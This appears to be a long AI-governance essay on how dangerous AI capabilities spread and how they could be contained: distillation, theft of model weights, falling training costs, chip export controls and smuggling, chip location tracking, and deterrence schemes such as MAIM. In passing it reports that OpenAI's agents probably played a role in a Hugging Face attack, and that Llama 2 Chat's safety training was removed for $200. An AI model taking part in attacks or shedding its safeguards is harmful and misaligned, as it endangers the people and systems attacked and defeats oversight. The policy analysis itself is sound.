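In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a larger one. The new model therefore benefits from the original developer's heavy spending. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training computation, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho.

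Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that distillation explains much of China's recent progress, although several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. American companies have made their models harder to distil, partly by obscuring the step-by-step reasoning that the models produce before answering. Distillation lets a follower approach a stronger model's abilities cheaply, but the follower cannot expect to get far beyond them without other advances. The Decoder suggests that reliance on distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at the hardest cyber tasks. Because distillation requires the original model's outputs, a company that keeps a dangerous model to itself largely prevents others from distilling it.

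A private model can still be stolen. A thief who copies the weights skips the training run and gets the original model rather than an imitation, so the lag can shrink to zero. A government that stole a model and kept it secret would add one actor at the frontier, but if a thief published the model, everyone with the hardware to run it would join them. AI Safety Fundamentals lists poor information security among the factors that could speed up diffusion.

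Security is a weakest-link good among companies whose models are equally dangerous, since a thief needs to steal from only one of them. The problem is easier to manage when there are few frontier developers, but it does not go away.

### A danger threshold does not move

Even if followers always stay several months behind the leading companies, they are still worth worrying about, because danger depends on whether a system crosses a fixed threshold, not on whether it is the best in the world. A model that can guide a small group through making a lethal pathogen remains dangerous after a better model exists.

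*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects of better training methods. Under the "performance effect", a developer gets a more capable model for the same investment. Under the "access effect", more developers can afford a given capability. A rich developer therefore reaches a dangerous capability first. By the time later improvements bring it within reach of a developer with a moderate budget, the rich one has moved on to something more powerful, but the number of actors past the danger threshold has grown.

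Suppose that crossing the threshold costs $1 billion today. If training becomes g times more efficient each year and nothing else changes, the cost after t years is

$1 billion ÷ gᵗ.

After three years at g = 3, the cost is $1 billion divided by 27, or about $37 million. The table gives the cost under four estimates of g, and how long it takes to fall to each of three levels.

| Efficiency gain per year | Cost after three years | Time to $100 million | Time to $10 million | Time to $1 million |
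|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $37 million | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | $4.6 million | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 times | $1 million | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 16 times | $244,000 | 10 months | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |

### Where the efficiency estimates come from

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and others on models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large body of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two similar estimates, a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei and a calculation of around 3 by Gundlach and colleagues.

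The figure of 6 is the main result of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts models on a common scale even if they were not tested on the same benchmarks. Ho's own best guess is now 10, which includes later stages of training.

The highest figure comes from Aaron Scher of MIRI, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, he found the models released from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least computation so far, and measured how fast that minimum was falling. It fell by a median factor of 16 a year, or almost 60 on a weighted average. Scher distinguishes this catching up from progress at the frontier, since followers can distil existing models and know in advance that the capability is achievable. Catching up is the kind of progress relevant to the weakest-link objection.

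None of these numbers is precise. The 95 percent interval around the figure of 3 runs from 1.5 to 64. Ho gives an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50, so the billion-dollar capability could cost between $8,000 and $125 million after three years. Companies rarely disclose how much computation they use, and researchers have few models to compare at each level. Ho also accepts that his earlier estimate could be up to nine times too high because it assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time.

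Scher's data are especially noisy, with rates for individual capability levels ranging from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. One critic argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the high result. Scher removed both, and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable. When pressed for a forecast, the critic expected the computation needed to reach one recent benchmark score to fall about thirteenfold in a year, but warned that this would overstate real progress because developers tune their models for benchmarks.

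### What the calculation leaves out

The three-year calculation covers a single successful training run. It excludes failed experiments, researchers' salaries and much of the cost of data. Ho thinks better data may explain most of the measured gains, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it. A newcomer would have to buy similar data or generate it with someone else's model. Estimates of a distilled model's training cost usually leave out the computation used to train the larger model it learned from. This matters little if the follower can use an existing larger model, but it understates the cost of a first attempt without one.

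Small developers may also gain less from better methods than large ones do. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's pre-training gains to innovations that help more as training runs grow. In one experiment, replacing an older design with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 6 times as efficient at a very small scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale thirty times larger. If this pattern holds, the cost of a dangerous capability may fall more slowly once the training runs it requires are small. But the researchers ran only small experiments and extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude, so the pattern is far from certain at the scales that matter.

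Other omissions make the calculated window too long. The calculation leaves out the falling price of chips, which Gundlach and colleagues had to remove to isolate the gain from better methods. It also assumes that nobody has built the capability yet. If a company already has, followers may have been reducing the cost for months before any government recognizes the danger.

### Does it take a data centre to do harm?

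Defenders of the reply can say that the number of dangerous actors stays small even when a model's weights are public. On this view, a system that might take control from humanity would probably need to run as a vast number of copies for a long time, and only the owners of large data centres could do that.

In AISI's simulated attacks, each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. At advertised prices, a run that size cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same number of tokens for each of 1,200 agents, about as many as in the Hugging Face incident, would cost about $55,000 with GLM-5.2 and $1,400 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. This shows only that running this many agents is affordable, because these agents would be less capable than OpenAI's and AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders.

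Some harms need far fewer copies. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A model advising someone on making a pathogen might need only one copy on one machine. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier's performance within a year or less.

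Giving each of a million copies 100 million tokens, however, would cost $46 million at GLM-5.2's price, and running them all at once would require a large data centre. The reply therefore works fairly well for the danger from an AI system that needs a huge workforce, but poorly for the danger from a person who needs expert help and a single success. The two dangers need different estimates of how long the number of actors will stay small.

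### How long the window lasts

If a company near the frontier publishes a dangerous model's weights, the window is as long as the diffusion lag, which is about four to seven months on the main measurements and perhaps a year if public tests overstate the abilities of open-weight models. Training efficiency hardly matters in this case, since users get the capability without training anything. Defenders could use those months to prepare, but governments would have little time to negotiate.

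The window is longer if nobody publishes or steals the weights, because each new actor must then train its own model. Suppose the window closes when a capability that once cost $1 billion costs $10 million, which a great many companies and almost any government could afford. It would last about four years if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, two and a half years if 6-fold, and twenty months if 16-fold. At the same rates, a small group with $1 million would have to wait about six years, four years, and two and a half years. A shortage of advanced chips could lengthen all of these periods, while the chance to distil an existing model would shorten them.

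Preventing publication and theft could thus extend the window from months to years, and for now that is largely up to thirteen companies and two governments. This is the best part of the reply, but it requires the two governments to act together, because a rule that bound only American companies would leave seven Chinese developers free to publish models a few months behind the frontier.

Many in Washington would rather extend the US lead over China than reach an agreement. Amodei's September essay argues that the size of this lead limits how far democracies can slow down, and calls for making the lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. A longer lead would give American companies more time to be careful, but it would not stop Chinese developers from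 crossing a fixed danger threshold later or publishing the model that crossed it.

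## Controlling chips and other inputs that everyone needs

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to try to stay ahead of China. In principle, the same power could enforce safety rules. Chips are a chokepoint, an input that developers need and few suppliers provide. The states that control a chokepoint can refuse to supply anyone who ignores the rules, which constrains even developers and governments that never agreed to them. In the example of the ten jurisdictions, the nine strict governments could stop the company in the tenth by cutting off its chips, whatever the tenth's own law allowed.

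One reply to the weakest-link objection is to control inputs such as chips, which requires agreement among a few suppliers instead of all governments. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for governing AI through its hardware and listed many dangers of doing so.

### Who makes AI chips

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light prints the finest patterns, so makers of the most advanced chips depend on EUV machines. A fabrication plant uses these and other machines to make chips, usually from another company's design. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor and feeds it data quickly. Data centres link thousands of chips into clusters, and most AI developers rent time on a cluster from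 a cloud company.

A handful of companies dominate each stage. The market shares below come from Sastry and colleagues and date from about 2020 to 2023.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Fabrication of advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% of contract manufacturing at the most advanced levels, with Samsung making the rest |
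| Design of data-centre AI chips | Nvidia (US) | Over 90% |
| Cloud computing outside China | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (US) | Most of the market |

High-bandwidth memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. All of these markets are hard to enter. EUV machines, for instance, took several decades and billions of dollars to develop.

A developer needs every stage of this chain, so a refusal at any one stage stops the developer. Within a stage, however, every supplier has to refuse, because the developer can buy from any that still sells. Restraint among competing suppliers is therefore itself a weakest-link good. Lithography is the easiest stage to control because ASML has no competitor in EUV machines. Cloud computing is harder because any company that owns enough chips can rent them out.

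### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

Anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model at almost no cost, and no government can recall a training method after someone has published it. A chip, however, is a physical object with limited capacity. While one developer is using all of that capacity, no one else can use the chip, and whoever holds it can exclude other users by disconnecting it.

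Chips are also easy to count. An inspector who knows the number and speed of a developer's chips can calculate the largest training run the developer could complete in a given time. Skilled researchers matter too, but nobody can measure talent this precisely, and civil liberties rightly limit how far governments can control it.

Large clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 Nvidia H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and they cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a capacity of around 100 megawatts or more in 2023. Rules for such facilities need not affect ordinary computing, because only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip.

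Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing, though, because most large data centres also do work unrelated to AI. A determined government could also build one underground. Cloud companies can help because they bill customers by usage, so they know who has rented enough computing power for a large training run. They can report this without reading the customer's data.

Sastry and colleagues accept that governments will also regulate how people use AI, but argue that this isn't enough for the worst dangers. Regulators would struggle to find every copy of a published or stolen model, whereas training a frontier model requires a large cluster.

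### Export licences and foreign-made goods

The United States controls chips mainly through export licences. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of chips above certain performance levels and of the equipment for making them. It revised the rules a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) and related regulations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who called the result "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime".

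Licences for American exports would achieve little if buyers could get the same goods elsewhere. The United States therefore claims authority, under its foreign direct product rules, over some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology or software. A chip made in Taiwan can require an American licence, even after a foreign company builds it into a server. In December 2024, BIS added two more such rules and placed controls on high-bandwidth memory. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the aims are to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its efforts to build its own chip industry.

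### Customer checks by cloud companies

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could often rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology.

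A rule that BIS released on 16 November reverses this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. Suppliers must find out who the data centre's customers are, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will divert them.

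The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold equals about 750 H100s. At half their peak speed, 750 H100s would take about six months to match the computation Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, on Epoch's estimate, and about 42 years to match Grok 4's. So the rule would prevent the largest training runs, but a developer behind the frontier could still train a model like Kimi K2.5 if it were willing to wait.

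Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express, *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). That suggests rented chips mattered a great deal, but the rule may not survive a court challenge. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had urged Congress to pass a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legal authority.

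### Chips that report their location

Export controls depend on the seller's government being able to tell what happens to a chip after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the controls provide no way to do this. One remedy is to check the chip's location by having a server at a known location send it a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. If the server is in Singapore, such a chip cannot be in mainland China. A slower reply proves little, because network delays could account for it. The method also fails if a smuggler can copy the chip's secret key to a device near the server.

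In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but on 30 November it announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia's location-tracking software.

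The bill would not necessarily make chips report their location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic inspections, and gives it up to a year to impose one. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that inspections should be random so that owners cannot move hardware before the inspectors arrive. Prosecutors in New York allege that smugglers went further and showed inspectors replica servers while the real ones went to China.

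Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence package, Eastland reported on 4 December in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The AI Overwatch Act would block, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the Match Act would further restrict chipmaking tools. None of the three is law yet, but Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century.

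Sastry and colleagues also discuss more intrusive hardware. A chip could hold a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically, and slow down or stop working when the licence expires. This would let a government punish violations remotely. It would also give hackers, or an AI system that had escaped control, a way to disable computers that other people depend on. Sastry and colleagues call such ideas highly speculative.

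### H200 sales and the chips waiting in Hong Kong

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip from its older Hopper generation, to approved Chinese customers. BIS set the conditions in January, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports. Nvidia could sell China at most half as many chips as it shipped to American customers, independent testers in the United States had to examine the chips, and the government would collect a 25 percent tariff. Washington later approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

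The Chinese government then held up the purchases by not approving large-scale imports. As a result, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by November, although several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each (Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it was no longer shipping them, but did not explain why (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

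### How many chips smugglers move

David Peters, the official in charge of export enforcement, confirmed at a congressional hearing that smuggling is going on. A Democratic congresswoman there said BIS had only 11 officers checking on buyers overseas (Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*).

The proven cases are small compared with the estimates. C4ADS, a non-profit that studies illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia chips from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, enough to buy about 430 H100s at 2025 prices. Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston businessman, pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. In the New York case, prosecutors say that an intermediary bought $2.5 billion of servers and that at least $510 million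 of equipment went to China. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* cautions against confusing the two sums.

Because some smuggling goes undetected, researchers can only estimate the total. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and the Institute for Progress, which studies innovation policy, assumes 276,000 for 2026 (Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026)). Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China as much computing power as 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips in China could draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, which Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*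 converts to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips, depending on the type.

Even the low end of Epoch's range is enough for two simultaneous 100-day training runs the size of Grok 4's. No single developer has all the smuggled chips, and their owners also need them to serve customers. But the controls have evidently not stopped China from getting enough hardware to train a frontier model.

Export controls seem to have limited China's total computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that total in two independent ways, by counting chips and by working backwards from what Chinese models need. Both methods gave about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, including chips rented abroad, though ChinaTalk trusts the figure only to within a factor of ten. The United States has far more by every published estimate, and Chinese companies would have little reason to pay smugglers'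 prices if they could get enough chips legally.

### Existing models need far fewer chips

Chip controls restrict large training runs much more than the use of existing models. Sastry and colleagues note that running one copy of a frontier model may take only a few dozen chips. They also cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics chip and $200.

Some specialized models also take little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed could train it in under five months, and officials enforcing export controls could not reliably find so few chips. The cost of training a general model to a given level of capability is falling every year.

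Defenders of chip controls answer that this is why governments should act at the training stage, before there is a dangerous model to copy. They can add that companies already use most of their AI chips to run models instead of training them, so a chip shortage would still limit anyone who needed to run a very large number of AI agents, but it would not stop a small group that needed only one copy of a published model.

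### Controls encourage rival suppliers

A country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make them. Since the first controls, Huawei has made considerable progress with its Ascend chips, which are slower than Nvidia's but good enough for many Chinese customers (Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*). American officials hoped that selling the H200 to China would reduce its incentive to make its own chips. A successful Chinese chip industry would also weaken American controls on other countries, because it could sell chips to them.

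Defenders reply that China was seeking independence from American chips long before October 2022. When Washington offered to sell H200s, Beijing held back imports, partly to favour domestic processors, which gives this reply some support. If China intends to replace American chips anyway, selling it more of them gives it computing power without preserving much American influence.

Replacement has also been slow. Chinese developers had produced 22 notable models by 2025 but had trained only two of them on Chinese chips, according to Expansión. The Institute for Progress calculated that if China received no American AI chips in 2026, legally or illegally, the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China that year. Nobody has achieved such a complete ban, but the estimate gives some idea of how far Chinese production has to go. Controls on ASML's machines matter more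 than controls on finished chips because they slow the growth of the replacement industry. They probably delay it by years, and governments still have to decide how to use that time.

### Suppliers have to agree with one another

American controls depend partly on foreign companies such as ASML, which expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue this year and so has a reason to resist further restrictions. China can also retaliate. It has restricted exports of raw materials that chipmakers need, and its commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures to the November rule (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)).

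Under the proposed US Match Act, officials would negotiate with key allies for a period, after which the administration would impose the controls on foreign companies itself. Lawmakers have already softened the bill. An earlier version would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the current version only requires them to get American permission.

The United States can compel foreign companies as long as they cannot easily do without American technology, which for now is true of most of the chip industry. But each time it does so, it gives them another reason to look for substitutes. A joint policy would last longer, and it needs only a few governments, chiefly those of the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It would be much easier to negotiate than a treaty among all states, but those governments would have to agree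 on what counts as reckless AI development as well as on who their rivals are.

### The holdouts that chokepoints reach

Chokepoints work best against a small, lax state with no chip industry. Suppose a company in such a state wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model. To finish in 100 days, it would need about 23,000 H100s, which would cost roughly $720 million and draw around 30 megawatts. The United States could refuse to license the chips, or supply them only if the state adopted a law on testing. The November rule already lets BIS add countries to the five that need licences.

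Smuggling is a weakness even here, because 23,000 chips is only about 3.5 percent of the number Epoch estimates smugglers had brought into China. But a small state has fewer places to hide such a cluster, and its government is more vulnerable to sanctions. The state can still download an open-weight model and run it on whatever chips it has.

China is a much harder case. The controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive there, but Chinese developers are only months behind the frontier. Chip controls alone will not make them test their models or keep the weights private. The controls could also make a safety agreement less attractive to Beijing by convincing it that American talk of safety is a cover for competition. In November, though, the two countries' presidents met and discussed AI three days after BIS released its new rule, so chip controls and talks about AI can coexist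 for now.

The US government has not used its control over chip exports to require anyone to develop AI safely. The main conditions on H200 sales concern supply, security and revenue. For the five countries that newly need licences, BIS will consider US national security, US foreign policy and how well each country enforces export controls. A careless developer in a trusted country can buy chips as easily as a careful one. The government could change this without new technology, since a licence can carry almost any condition, but someone would first have to decide what safe development requires.

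These controls barely reach American developers, because their own government imposes them. In 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of safety tests, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Export policy has been just as unstable. The Biden administration's last framework for chip exports, from January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers and controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and formally rescinded it last month.

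Control of a chokepoint also gives a government power over its allies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cybersecurity, describes a US government letter that required a licence before Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could go to any foreign person anywhere. A government with that authority can keep a dangerous model from spreading, but it can also deny allies the tools they need to defend themselves while its own companies continue developing the technology.

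The defenders' best answer is that no single country controls the whole supply chain. American companies design the chips but need Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make them, so the suppliers could in principle restrain one another. Sastry and colleagues describe a technical form of shared control, in which chips would start a very large training run only after several parties approved it with cryptographic signatures. Nuclear weapons have a similar safeguard, which requires more than one authorized person to unlock them. Shared control would directly address the problem of an unchecked supplier, although each party's veto could also block useful research.

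The technology is unproven, and the United States would have to accept the restriction on its own companies. The Dutch or Taiwanese government could try to pressure it into accepting by withholding machines or chips, but both rely on the United States for defence. Chokepoints can therefore help the United States and China enforce an agreement on smaller states, but they cannot make the United States join one.

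## Deterring reckless developers and states

The United States and China both have enough chips to train frontier models, so refusing to sell them more will not make either government careful, but a threat might. Deterrence means discouraging an act by threatening punishment or by making success unlikely. It does not need its target's consent, so in principle it can influence a holdout that ignores every treaty.

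Punishment, such as economic sanctions, leaves violators worse off even if they get what they wanted. Denial convinces them that the attempt will probably fail. For example, a government could punish a company by fining it for an illegal training run, or it could use denial by secretly corrupting the run so that the model never works, which deters anyone who expects such sabotage.

### When a threat is large enough

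Suppose that breaking a rule is worth G to a developer, that the authorities detect violations with probability p, and that the penalty is F. A developer that cares only about its expected profit will obey if

p × F > G.

If a developer gains 100 from breaking a rule and the penalty is 150, the chance of detection must exceed 100/150, or about 67 percent, to deter it. Authorities that detect only one violation in ten would need a penalty above 1,000, which may be more than the developer owns. Deterrence is easier if a developer that gets caught also forfeits its gain. If p is the chance of detection, the developer then expects (1 − p) × 100 − p × 150 from breaking the rule, so any chance above 40 percent is enough.

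Detection doesn't deter anyone who expects to go unpunished. If a state believes that a violation has a 90 percent chance of being detected, but that its rivals would then be only 50 percent likely to dare to respond, it sees a 45 percent chance of punishment. A penalty of 150 then amounts to an expected penalty of 67.5, which would not deter the state if it could keep a gain of 100.

A threat also deters less when violations are detected slowly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that have agreed to slow down together but can see one another's internal progress only after a lag. A longer lag lets a company build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to discover that its own agents had probably played a role, so a rival watching from outside could easily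 take longer to notice a concealed violation.

Deterrence by denial depends instead on the project's chance of success. Suppose a state can spend 20 on a project with a prize worth 100. The project is worth starting unless rivals can push its chance of success below 20 percent. Sabotage that cuts the chance from 80 to 40 percent makes the world safer, but it does not deter the state from trying.

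Whether these conditions hold depends on who the weak link is. A rival state, a profit-seeking company, a developer that is sincerely mistaken about safety, and a person who wants destruction respond to threats in very different ways.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterring states relies mainly on denial. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

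Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) acknowledge in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that the analogy between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is loose. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it is finished. The saboteur does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

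MAIM is meant to restrain holdouts without a treaty or a world authority. Each great power enforces limits on its rivals because it fears them. Recklessness adds to that fear, because a state that loses control of a superintelligence endangers everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore expect even a country's allies to object if it takes that risk.

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, tests MAIM against a checklist from deterrence theory. The rival must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing a line that everyone understands and others can monitor. The state making the threat needs the ability and the will to carry it out, and the threatened harm must outweigh what the rival could gain. The rival must also respond to incentives. Abecassis thinks MAIM, as proposed, fails on most of these points.

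### Seeing the project and recognizing the line

Spies and satellites can find large data centres. But Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that they may miss better algorithms, which can matter as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025. An intelligence agency could miss a similar advance in a secret project. It could also raise a false alarm. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and concluding that China is about to build a superintelligence.

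False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one in twenty suspicious projects is a real bid for dominance, and an intelligence agency flags 90 percent of the real bids but also 10 percent of the other projects. Out of 1,000 suspicious projects, it would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects. If its government attacked every flagged project, about two-thirds of the attacks would be mistakes.

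Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to respond to activity that it can't see without inspections. A state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets until its rival admitted inspectors, but that would be closer to blackmail than to limited deterrence. States could spy instead, but Arnold points out that an agent who can monitor a project may also be able to steal its secrets and speed up AI development in the agent's own country.

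Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence about rivals makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair comparison with an unregulated race, but it does not make MAIM's threat of sabotage more reliable, since a state that expects to go unnoticed has little reason to hold back.

Even with perfect intelligence about each other's AI projects, states would need to agree on what would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and design their successors. Abecassis objects that this threshold comes very late. A state that already uses AI for most of its research could remove the remaining human researchers gradually, without taking a step large enough to justify an attack. If the last stage took only days or weeks, rivals would not have time to respond.

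Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put that stage at months to years. They also argue that a threat can deter without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia does not know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down its aircraft, but that the uncertainty still restrains it.

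These examples show that a vague threshold can deter. But both governments can recognize a power cut or an aircraft crossing a border, and no comparable event marks the gradual automation of research. The US-China dialogue would be the obvious place to define such an event, although the two governments have not yet defined even an "AI incident".

Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals can observe these more easily and would have more time to act. But states would also have to give up or delay much useful AI, as they would under MIRI's draft treaty.

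### Stopping the project without starting a war

Hendrycks and Khoja consider frontier projects easy to disrupt. Their data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is poor, and powerful states could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years. Protecting a project from disruption would take time and money that its owner wants to spend on research.

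Abecassis expects sabotage to cause delay rather than failure. A developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI chips spread across many sites and owners would be harder to destroy, and an operator who noticed an attack could turn off the power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over racing, also describes deterrence as more likely to slow AI development than to halt it permanently.

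Delay may not deter a state that expects to win in the end. The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a further difficulty in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it halts the project itself or a rival sabotages it, so sabotage would leave it about as badly off as giving in. In the earlier example, a state that tries and fails loses the 20 it spent, which is small compared with a prize of 100 and smaller still compared with world domination.

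Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence altogether. A state that expects sabotage has to spend resources on protection, and it may avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it protects its project and refuses to negotiate, its rivals at least learn its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but it gives up much of the claim that the threat would stop a determined state.

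MAIM also places conflicting demands on computer security. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it requires projects secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage. Few security measures can do both, so a company that leaves itself open to a foreign intelligence service may also be open to a thief who will publish the model. But very strong security would also be dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that states unable to use cyberattacks or other sabotage would have only missiles left to threaten with.

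Some American analysts already take that possibility seriously. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, has written about how Washington should respond if China is first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human reasoning. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, his options include infiltration, cyberattacks and, most dangerous of all, missiles and bombs. The same article says that Iran has hit Amazon data centres with missiles, so data centres are already military targets, though striking one inside a nuclear-armed country would be a far greater escalation.

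To keep a conflict from spreading, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building data centres far from cities and making clear which responses would come first. Gradual escalation gives the target a chance to back down, but also gives each side more opportunities to misjudge the other. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that its owner may see an attack on it as more aggressive than the attacker intended.

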